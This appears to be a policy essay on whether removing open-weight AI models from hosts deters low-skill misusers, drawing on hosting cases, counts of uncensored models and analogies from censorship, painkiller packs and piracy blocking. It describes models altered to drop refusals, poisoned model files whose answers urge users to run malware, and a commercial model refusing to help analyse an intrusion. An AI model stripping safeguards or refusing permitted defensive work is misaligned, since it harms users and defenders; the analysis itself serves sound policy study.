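# Whether partial friction against low-skill users justifies takedowns of open-weight models

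## What can a takedown still do, and what do the two sides claim?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies, universities and hobbyists publish these models on public websites. A model is occasionally taken down because its developer has second thoughts, the website finds that it breaks the site's rules, or a government objects. Deleting it from the website is easy, but nobody can delete the copies that other people have already saved.

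People disagree about whether taking down a model is still worth the trouble. Defenders point out that many people who would misuse a model have little skill or patience and will give up when the obvious download link disappears. Critics reply that the worst harms, such as a biological attack, come mainly from capable people, who will find another copy. Both claims are plausible and compatible, which is partly why the dispute is hard to follow.

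### How a model gets from its developer to its users

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm uses enormous quantities of text or images to adjust the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes. The result is a set of files containing the weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts. Copying the finished files costs about as much as copying any other large file.

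A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface, in which case the model is closed. Or it can let anyone download the weights. It usually still keeps the training data and training code to itself, so "open-weight" describes most of these models better than "open source". For a takedown, the important fact about the release is whether the weights have left the developer's control.

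Developers usually release open weights through a host, a platform that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face is a leading example, and Civitai does the same for image generators. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how such platforms lower the technical barriers for hundreds of thousands of users. For example, the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, provides the weight files, a few lines of code that fetch and load them, a link for chatting with the model in a browser, and instructions for running it on one's own hardware.

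Some people then compress or convert the files into repackaged copies that run on ordinary computers. Others alter the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and upload this uncensored model under their own names. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags advertising such an alteration in July 2026. A copy offered by someone other than the original publisher is called a mirror. Re-uploading matters most for people who could not make these changes themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-developed, points out that a professional team can strip the safeguards once, after which ordinary users can download and run the unsafe version.

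If the host deletes the original page, people who have already downloaded the files lose nothing. People who only chatted with the model on the host's site lose access at once if the host also closes the chat. Those who want the weights but don't have them yet must find a mirror, decide whether to trust it, and perhaps work out how to run the model without the page's instructions. What a takedown of an open-weight model can do is add this friction, meaning the extra time, skill, money or risk involved in getting and using the weights.

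*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, one closed and one open-weight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It does not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

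### Developers, hosts and governments

How much friction a takedown creates depends partly on who carries it out. A developer can delete its official page but not copies on other people's accounts, so mirrors and repackaged versions can stay up, even on the same host. A licence doesn't help much either. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that restrictions on downstream use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore.

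A host can reach further because it can remove the original and every derivative it finds on its platform. It can also remove one model and leave similar ones up. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose publisher had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found another uncensored version from the same publisher still available to anyone who accepted some conditions, along with rival versions from other accounts. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others. In 2024 Gorwa and Veale described hosts as regulating themselves without clear legal guidance while outsiders pressed them to remove particular models. Tse and colleagues now regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main remaining points of control once the weights are public.

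A government can order a developer or a host to act, and such an order can take a closed model offline for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

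The same letter to the publisher of an open-weight model would have closed only a web page. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that access controls, rate limits and monitoring all depend on the developer standing between the user and the model, which is no longer the case when someone runs the weights at home. A government could go further and order every host in its territory to remove a model. It could also ban open weights altogether, which the United States was considering in August 2026, according to Udinmwen's *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even then, copies would remain on hosts abroad and on hard disks everywhere.

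### Where the "significant barrier" comes from

Section 3.4 of the International AI Safety Report contains the most prominent statement of the friction view. Bengio and colleagues write that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove models, which makes copies hard for some people to find and puts "a significant barrier" in the way of "many casual malicious users". They add that motivated actors can still get a copy if someone has rehosted the model or stored it locally.

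The part about motivated actors is nearly self-evident. The part about casual ones is an empirical claim, but it doesn't specify how many people "many" means or how long the barrier holds. Bengio and colleagues give no figure, and their only citation is the Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan, a hate-speech model that the host blocked in 2022. The page shows that a host can block access to a model, but not how many people looked for the model afterwards, how many of them failed to find it, or whether any of those who failed meant harm.

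Casper and colleagues make a similar claim, that ceasing to serve a model can make it "much less accessible", and cite two works on the release of AI models. This agreement is weaker evidence because Stephen Casper and Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents. Casper and colleagues also explain that better evidence is scarce because use of open-weight models is so dispersed that researchers have trouble tracking where a model goes and what people do with it.

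The claim may still be true. People who have studied open-weight models closely think that removal stops many casual misusers, and their opinion deserves some weight. But it is a judgment, and anyone who quotes the "significant barrier" as a measured result is relying on one web page.

### The two arguments

A low-skill user is someone who relies on easy sources and ready-made tools. They may lack skill in computing, in the harmful field itself, or both. A gifted biologist, for example, may not know how to use a command line. A capable actor is a person, group or state with the skill, money and persistence to find a copy of a removed model or a substitute, meaning another model or tool that serves the same purpose about as well.

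The argument for takedowns then runs as follows.

1. Some of the people who would use the model to do harm are low-skill users.
2. A takedown stops a share of them from getting the model or a substitute. (*Needs evidence.*)
3. Some of the people it stops would otherwise have done harm. (*Needs evidence.*)
4. The harm prevented outweighs what the takedown costs everyone else. (*Needs evidence.*)
5. Therefore the takedown is worth doing.

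And the argument against them:

1. Copies survive the takedown, and capable actors will find one or make do with a substitute.
2. Catastrophes come mainly from capable actors. (*Needs evidence.*)
3. Therefore the takedown leaves the risk of catastrophe about where it was.
4. The lesser harms that it does prevent are not worth its cost. (*Needs evidence.*)
5. Therefore the takedown is not worth doing.

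A takedown's effect on access can be measured by the deterred share, the fraction of a group that, because of the takedown, does not obtain a usable model within a stated time. The time limit matters because a barrier that delays everyone by a weekend perhaps deters no one over a longer period. The measure must also account for substitutes. When Hugging Face removed one uncensored GLM-5.3 but left others up, visitors could still find one through another search result. This suggests that the deterred share for that removal was small and that it led to displacement, a move to another source rather than a fall in misuse. Clearing the whole platform of such models might deter many more people. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, defends friction on roughly these grounds. He grants that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards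 themselves, but says there is a gap between that and unrestricted distribution on a mass scale.

Some of the people who give up after a takedown would never have done harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for uncensoring models, told Stokel-Walker that the procedure merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and presumably many curious people want one. Malicious users who give up because a download link is dead might have given up later anyway, at the first difficult step. This is more likely for harms that take many difficult steps, such as making a pathogen, than for those that take very few once the software runs, such as making a fake nude of a classmate. The number of prevented downloads therefore doesn't measure the number of prevented harms, and the ratio between them will differ from one kind of harm to another.

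The sources differ on who is likely to cause a catastrophe. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk from them sits mainly with well-resourced actors, which favours the critics. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports a broad consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, with tasks from creating novel pathogens to automated cyberattacks. Such help is called uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using the model. If models provide enough uplift, people who count as low-skill today will be able to do what only capable actors can do now, and the premise that the risk sits mainly with capable actors will stop being true. Even if capable actors account for nine tenths of a catastrophic risk, the remaining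 tenth may be large by any ordinary standard. The critics overlook that tenth when they conclude that a takedown leaves the risk "about where it was" because the risk sits "mainly" with capable actors.

Both sides tend to give little attention to what legitimate users would lose in a takedown. Open weights let scientists examine a model directly, let developers adapt it to languages that big companies neglect, and let a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines. Defenders of computer networks use them too. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), on the company's blog, recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models, which did not work. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that it turned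 to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, after a commercial model refused. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but losing a mainstream model like GLM 5.2 would still hurt defenders. Removing only a variant that its publisher advertises for attacks would presumably hurt them much less, because the original would still be available.

### "Worth doing" and "enough"

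The two arguments are compatible much of the time. They often seem to contradict each other because people on each side switch between concluding that a takedown is worth doing and concluding that it is enough to make the risk acceptable.

Write *R* for the harm to expect from a published model if nobody takes it down, *r* for the part of that harm that a takedown would prevent, *c* for the cost of the takedown, and *T* for the most harm that society is prepared to tolerate from the model. Then:

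- the takedown is worth doing if *r* > *c*;
- the takedown is enough if *R* − *r* ≤ *T*.

Neither condition implies the other. If removing an image generator from the main hosts would halve the number of people who find fake nudes of themselves online, with almost no burden on anyone else, the takedown would clearly be worth doing. The remaining victims would still rightly object to being told that the problem was now acceptable. If a model is too weak to do much damage, its risk was tolerable from the start, so a takedown meets the condition for "enough" even though it isn't worth doing.

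Without its fourth premise, that the lesser harms are not worth the cost of preventing them, the critics' argument is only that takedowns are not enough to prevent catastrophe. That argument may well be good, but it is not a reason to leave a model up. To conclude that takedowns are not worthwhile, critics have to show that *r* is smaller than *c*, and the existence of mirrors where capable actors can find a copy does not show this.

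Defenders of takedowns can make the opposite mistake. When a developer decides before release whether a model's risk is acceptable, it may count on hosts to remove the model if something goes wrong. Tse and colleagues allow this to some extent. In their middle category, risks are tolerable only when developers and hosting platforms both put mitigations in place. In their highest category, release stops, and if a published model turns out to belong there, they leave its management to the wider ecosystem because nobody can reverse the release. A developer that uses future takedowns to justify publishing is assuming a particular value of *r*, and so far there is little evidence for any particular value. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable by itself. If the prospect of takedowns makes developers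 more willing to publish, the extra risk from those releases belongs in *c*.

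## How hard is it to get a working copy after a takedown?

Suppose someone with an ordinary laptop and no programming experience hears about a model that a host removed last week. To get a working copy, they have to complete several steps. The takedown makes only some of these steps harder, so its effect depends on where this person would have got stuck anyway.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility. A model is available if someone has released it, and accessible to a particular person if that person also has the means to use it. Accessibility depends on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (such as a chat window that spares the user from writing code) and utility (for example, documentation good enough to work from). The paper does not measure how many people each barrier stops. Critics of takedowns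 who point out that copies survive are talking about availability, while defenders who expect people to give up are talking about accessibility. Both can be right, because a model can stay available for years after a takedown and still be out of reach for most people who hear about it.

For the person with the laptop, a takedown affects the steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Effect of a takedown |
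|---|---|
| Learning that the model exists | None, or the publicity makes it easier |
| Finding a copy | Harder, especially if the host removes mirrors as well as the original |
| Trusting the copy | Harder if the original publisher was well known |
| Downloading it | None, once the person has found a copy |
| Converting it | Harder if the repackaged copies have gone too |
| Running it | None on the person's own hardware; a paid service may drop the model or keep it |

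### Finding a copy of GPT-4chan or WizardLM-2

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a message board full of racist and antisemitic abuse. The Gradient (2022) reports that his bots used it to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board within a few days. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale report that visitors could download it with a single click or try it in the browser, and that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case.

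Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan in stages. It first switched off the browser version. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in KCramer's discussion thread *Decision to Post* that the company did not want to make the model easier to use. It then rushed out a gating feature, which limits who can access the files, and applied it to the model. Soon afterwards it blocked the model completely. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quoted the company as saying it kept the block because it could find no licence or gate that would restrict the model to research. Gating limits who can download the files from Hugging Face, but anyone who gets them can pass them on.

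By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several were offering copies elsewhere and posting links on Twitter, Reddit and Kilcher's Discord server. In the Hugging Face discussion, one user complained that the files would no longer load, and another, without being asked, replied with links to copies on two other sites.

Finding a copy of GPT-4chan in June 2022 took little more than reading the comments. People who had only wanted to type prompts into a browser were worse off, because the weights are useless to someone who can't run them. The Gradient claimed that academics clearly weren't behind the 1,400 downloads, but this was a guess. Running a bot also required code to post to the message board. Kilcher did not release his, and writing it may well have been the hardest part.

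In the second case, Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2, a language model they had built on an existing open-weight model, on 15 April 2024. They deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The next day the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, in a statement reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024). 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already saved the model and uploaded it again to both sites. In June 2026 the team's Hugging Face account listed no public models, so the official version does not seem to have returned there.

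The withdrawal also drew attention to WizardLM-2. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, already had the model on its servers and kept offering it under another name. It described a surge of interest from Reddit users who presumed the model was toxic. OctoAI then had a testing company, Vijil, run 9,900 toxicity tests, in which higher scores meant less toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the model it was built on. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a reassuring result. But if the result is right, the withdrawal increased interest in a model that was less toxic than its predecessor, and the takedown had little harm to prevent.

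For a low-skill user, the cases differ mainly in who carried out the takedown. Hugging Face, as the host, blocked GPT-4chan, and people passed copies around on other sites. Microsoft deleted only its own upload of WizardLM-2, so mirrors could appear on the site where people were already looking. Users can also find an alternative on the same site when a host removes one version of a model but leaves competing versions up, as Hugging Face did with an uncensored GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker wrote about.

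Both cases probably make mirrors look more common than they are. GPT-4chan and WizardLM-2 were in the news on the day they disappeared, and many people wanted them. An obscure model might leave no mirror, and no journalist would write about it. Advance notice presumably makes mirrors more likely. For example, 404 Media reported that Civitai users archived thousands of image models that the site had said it would ban.

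### Who makes the copies that run on a laptop?

The files a developer publishes are often too big for a laptop or in the wrong format, so people who can't convert them rely on volunteers to do it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts these volunteers' work, but only for uncensored models.

The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms and checking every upload from 15 known producers. It found 17,727 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files). GPT-5, a language model, labelled 3,471 of them as original uncensored models and 8,164 as repackaged copies. Most of the rest were false hits.

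Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, but the copies are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while everyone else's average just under two. The overall average also doesn't show how many originals have no copies. Deleting one of those would remove the only version on the site.

Most people who uncensor models don't repackage them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 of these producers. Only 24% of them also repackage models, and 61% published a single model. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the copies.

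These figures support the critics of takedowns. If a host deletes an original, the repackaged copies usually stay up on accounts the producer doesn't control. Those copies are the versions a laptop owner would have wanted anyway. 10a Labs concludes that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability.

10a Labs's main example is less convincing. The second-largest repackaging account had published 936 copies, about 11% of the total, but the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the copies persist downstream, but doesn't say how many do or how long a newcomer would need to find one. Anyone who hadn't saved the files lost access to those copies on Hugging Face, which would matter less if other accounts had repackaged the same models.

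This concentration also means that a host could delete about half of the ready-to-run copies by removing the uncensored files of three accounts. The host would need to pick out those files rather than close the accounts, because one of the three has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as uncensored copies. It is unknown how quickly other volunteers would replace the deleted copies, but it might not take them long because much of the conversion is semi-automated.

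10a Labs also looked at what people build with these models, and those findings favour the defenders. It found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The README, the page of instructions that comes with the code, mentions Ollama in 43% of the applications and downloading directly from Hugging Face in only 14%. Ollama is a program for running models at home, and a single command fetches a model from its own online registry.

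The number of copies matters less here than how easy they are to reach. Of the applications, 499 use a single family of uncensored models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in the Ollama registry. Only 109 use models from the producer whose work has about 1,800 repackaged copies. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, when the registry was maturing and before uncensored models began appearing on Hugging Face in large numbers that November.

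The people who write such applications can program and could use a harder method. If even they tend to choose the source that takes one command, convenience presumably matters even more to people with less skill. Removing a model from a popular registry might then do more good than removing the original upload.

However, people who take the easy route while it is open would not necessarily give up if it closed, and 10a Labs did not observe anybody before and after a takedown. A programmer who lost the one-command version might have found another in ten more minutes. The rise in applications may also have had other causes, such as better models. And a README may mention Ollama only because the application uses the program, wherever the weights came from.

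The critics' evidence has the same weakness. The existence of other copies shows that someone could have found a replacement, but not that the person with the laptop would have. The counts are also uncertain, because nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, several repositories can hold the same weights, and the search left out Chinese hosts, private repositories and direct downloads. To measure the share of people deterred, someone would have to follow people who were looking for a model when it came down and compare them with people looking for a similar model that stayed up.

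Even if a host removed every uncensored copy, it would still have the ordinary versions, and stripping the safeguards from those has become much easier. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 uncensored originals a month before an automated tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice says that the job used to need a senior data scientist and now needs internet access and a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz sells protection against such models, but the jump in monthly releases suggests that he is broadly right. Removing uncensored copies still stops people who wouldn't think of making their own, but it stops fewer of the others than it would have in 2024.

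### Trusting a stranger's copy

An unofficial copy of a model may contain malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. GGUF is the usual file format for models that people run at home. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. There may have been fewer victims than that, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people.

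The largest campaign used two uncensored models as bait. Each file contained a hidden program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. The attacker later changed the models' settings so that their answers would include a request to run a command that would start the hidden program.

People looking for uncensored models face a higher risk of malware than the overall rate of five in 3.27 million models. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the five, and at least four had names advertising that they were uncensored. Dividing those four by the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards gives a rate of about one in 3,000. This figure is rough because the two counts come from different months, and Düzgün may have missed malware hidden in some other way.

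The risk of malware might deter a careful person from downloading a stranger's file. A low-skill user is less likely to have heard of the danger or to know how to check for it, and may download the file and get infected. In that case the malware adds to the harm the takedown causes without preventing misuse, since some of the victims will be hobbyists and students who had no intention of misusing the model.

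A takedown increases the danger most when it removes a well-known developer's page and leaves only strangers' copies. It changes less for people who wanted an uncensored model, because they were already dealing with strangers.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories containing the malicious files by 29 November. On the same day, Cornelißen found a file identical to one of them on another registry, where its page showed 173 downloads. Hugging Face's takedown had not removed the file from the other registry, even though hardly anyone would defend keeping it online.

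### Running the model

Even without a takedown, most people can't afford the hardware to run some open-weight models. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips even in compressed form. At about $25,000 each, the chips would cost at least $200,000, before the cost of servers. The uncompressed model, with enough memory for long texts, needed twelve. By contrast, a small model that DeepSeek had derived from its much larger one could run on a personal computer.

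The cost has since fallen, but it is still more than a hobbyist would usually spend. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) puts the price of a private set-up for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, two of the strongest open-weight models, at £30,000 to £40,000. Hegghammer, an academic who works on jihadi propaganda and has experimented with running models at home since 2024, spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards. The best model these cards can run at a decent speed has 27 billion weights. It is much weaker than GLM-5.3 but stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025.

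Epoch AI, a research institute, is more optimistic about home computers, estimating that one gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to score well on benchmarks. Hegghammer's experience supports this, as he found that the gap widened in late 2025, when tool use became an important part of what models do and many weaker models could not handle it.

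Tse and colleagues sort potential users of frontier open-weight models into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can rework the whole system, and well-resourced actors have computing power comparable to the developer's own. The largest models require enough computing power and expertise to exclude most of the first two groups even before a takedown. The argument that ordinary users can run whatever a professional team has altered is therefore much stronger for small models. It applies to most uncensored models, because their makers tend to choose small ones. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards.

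Ordinary users can get around the hardware barrier by having a company run the model for them. Hegghammer reports that data-centre companies now offer the large open-weight models at a tenth to a twentieth of the price of the leading commercial ones. Customers of these data-centre companies don't need to find the weights, convert them or buy a graphics card. Deleting the download page doesn't affect them as long as the company keeps its own copy, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2.

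Some services also offer uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned one and sells access to several, in one case for 20 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) of input. It also found 110 applications that mention Telegram, where bots let people chat with an uncensored model without installing anything else. These users rely on a copy run by a more skilled operator, so a takedown meant to stop them has to reach the service as well as the host. That should be feasible with a registered company that takes payments, but much harder with an anonymous bot.

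Hardware already stops many people from running a model, so a takedown doesn't account for everyone who ends up without a working copy. Someone who could never have run GLM-5.3 and wouldn't have paid for a service doesn't count towards the deterred share. For the largest models, then, deleting the download page adds little friction for low-skill users. Most of the friction it does add falls on people with powerful hardware, who are also the most likely to find a mirror. Takedowns of small models could stop the largest number of low-skill users, provided that the takedown comes before volunteers have repackaged the model and spread it to other sites.

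## Whom have small obstacles stopped in other fields?

Nobody has measured whom model takedowns stop, but researchers have measured the effects of similar obstacles in other fields. Governments have blocked websites, reduced the size of painkiller packs and seized websites that sell cyberattacks. Determined people could get around all of these, just as they can find a mirror of a deleted model. Some of the obstacles still seemed to be working a decade later, while others had stopped working within weeks.

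### Blocked websites in China

China's government blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and the New York Times. People can get past this "Great Firewall" with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their traffic through another country. VPNs cost little, and in the mid-2010s ordinary people rarely got into trouble for using one, yet only about 3–5% of urban residents reported that they did. Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explains this by comparing the firewall to a tax, since getting past it takes time and money. In surveys, many people who knew about VPNs but didn't use one said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. VPN users were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

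Many of the 95% of the population who didn't get past this easily bypassed barrier may never have wanted to visit a blocked site. If so, they don't count towards the deterred share, and the figure supports takedowns less strongly than it appears to.

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by removing the barrier. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already had a way past the firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a fast VPN-like tool, free for 18 months, which recorded the foreign sites the students visited.

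Of the students who received only the tool, 55% activated it, whereas 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated that within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the tool then made little use of it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news sites. Multiplying these figures suggests that the firewall had been keeping at most about 2% of these students from reading foreign news regularly, since the rest didn't do so even when they were given the tool.

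They were much more interested in other things. The active users in this group spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang also report that about 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool at least once to look at pornography. The weak demand was for political news in particular, so we can't infer from the experiment how many people would make an effort to get an uncensored model.

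It does suggest that demand can grow. Another group of students received the tool along with four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Newsletters describing the blocked sites made no visible difference, but small payments did. Students could earn $2.50 by answering a question whose answer was on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. Many kept reading the paper after the payments stopped, and 23% of the group later paid to keep the tool. People who have already used a model may likewise try harder to replace it than people who have only heard of it.

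China's sudden block of Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, points the same way. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, counted the people who posted there with a location in mainland China. Their sample averaged 6,368 such users a day before the block and 3,376 a day in the month after it. About 47% had stopped, and the rest needed a VPN to carry on. One VPN app went from 1,229th to 6th in the Chinese iPhone download rankings overnight. The users who carried on tended to be those who got the most likes and comments.

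The 47% is the closest estimate in any of this research of the share of users deterred, although it covers only one month and only people who tag their location. It is a large share for an obstacle anyone could get around with an app. But many of the others learned to use a VPN because of the block, and some of them went on to join Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Something similar could happen after a takedown, because a person who learns to find and convert one missing model can use the same skills to get others.

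Timing may explain why the firewall kept more people off Twitter than off Instagram. China blocked Twitter in 2009, before most Chinese internet users had a reason to miss it. By a rough calculation from Hobbs and Roberts, Hong Kong, which has no firewall, had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland in 2014. Some of that gap exists because people on the mainland could use Chinese alternatives such as Weibo. If timing matters in the same way for models, a takedown will stop more people when it comes before the model is popular.

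### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. People could still buy it without a prescription. Any effect would come mostly from people having less of it at home in a crisis.

Hawton and Simkin's *UK Legislation on Analgesic Packs* reports that suicides from paracetamol and aspirin-type drugs fell by 22% in the year after pack sizes were reduced and stayed lower for the next two years. Overdoses of ibuprofen rose, but with little or no effect on deaths. Hawton and his colleagues later extended the analysis to 2009 and estimated that there were 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years, a reduction of 43%, according to HospiMedica's *Smaller Pack Sizes Reduce Paracetamol Deaths*. An average of 121 people a year still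 died of paracetamol poisoning, according to Medical Xpress' *43 percent reduction in deaths* (2013).

It is less certain that the smaller packs caused the fall. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared paracetamol with other causes of death in England and Wales between 1993 and 2004. The paracetamol death rate dropped abruptly when the law came in, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell in much the same way. Antidepressants are the better comparison because they were available only on prescription and the new limits didn't apply to them, whereas the same law restricted aspirin. Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the law had done more than coincide with a general decline in fatal poisonings. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol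 (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, remarked that readers might understandably find this puzzling, given that average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom* also reports that the benefits did not appear in Scotland.

The national figures also don't settle whether people turned to other methods. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports that paracetamol suicides in England and Wales fell from 149 in 1997 to 69 in 2009, while the rate of suicide by other methods hardly changed. But the review's margin of error for other methods includes a rise of 2%, which would be over 90 deaths a year, more than the fall of 80 in paracetamol suicides. Even if everyone had switched to another method, the figures might not have shown it.

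There is better evidence on whom smaller packs could help. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, studied 127 people who came to a hospital after an overdose in 2022. Of these, 77% had taken tablets already in the home. Those who had bought tablets for the purpose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent (11.2 against 6.8) and took about twice as many tablets. The study could not include anyone whom the limits had stopped. But its results fit the usual explanation that smaller packs protect people who act on impulse with whatever is at hand, and do much less for people who plan.

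A takedown could, in the same way, stop someone who wants to do harm on a bad evening but changes their mind by morning. It is less likely to stop someone whose plan takes months, because that person has had plenty of time to reconsider.

### Closing one piracy site or many

In 2012, British courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. The orders did not delete any files, so every film was still online.

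*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used data from a company that tracks volunteers' online activity. The blocks affected everybody at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the study tested whether people who had used the blocked sites heavily changed their behaviour more than people who had seldom used them.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did little. Its users went to other sites or got a VPN, and their visits to legal streaming services showed no lasting rise. After the later blocks, affected users visited legal services about 8% more in 2013 and 7–12% more in 2014 than they otherwise would have.

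Danaher and colleagues think the difference lies in the effort of finding and learning to use a new site. Most people who lose one source already know another. When 19 disappear together, the sites that remain are more likely to be unfamiliar, hard to use or full of malware. The idea that a big round of blocking frightens people fits the evidence less well, because fear should have reduced visits to all kinds of unblocked site. In 2013 visits fell only to unblocked sites that stored whole films, which people had often reached through links on the blocked sites. Visits to unblocked torrent sites, which worked without those links, did not fall.

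The effect was real but small. In 2014 the affected users averaged 2.37 visits a month to legal services, so the increase comes to one extra visit every four to six months. Their chance of taking out a new subscription rose by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Heavier users of the blocked sites also cut back on unblocked piracy sites in 2014, but that decline had begun before the block, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about its size. The data stop three months after each round of blocking, so users may have found new sites later. The film industry's trade association helps fund the Carnegie Mellon University research group that did the study, but it has no control over the results.

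Deleting films may do more than blocking access to them. Danaher and colleagues cite two earlier cases. When the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films, new link sites replaced it and legal viewing did not rise. When they closed Megaupload, which stored an enormous collection of mostly pirated files, studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5–8.5%. Replacing Megaupload meant finding and uploading all those files again.

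For models, these results suggest that removing uncensored versions from the main hosts all at once would work better than removing them one at a time. But pirates had a legal alternative, because Netflix offered much the same thing for a few pounds a month. An ordinary model that refuses harmful requests is a fair replacement for an uncensored one if the user was merely curious, but not if they want help with a crime.

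### Attack services that come back

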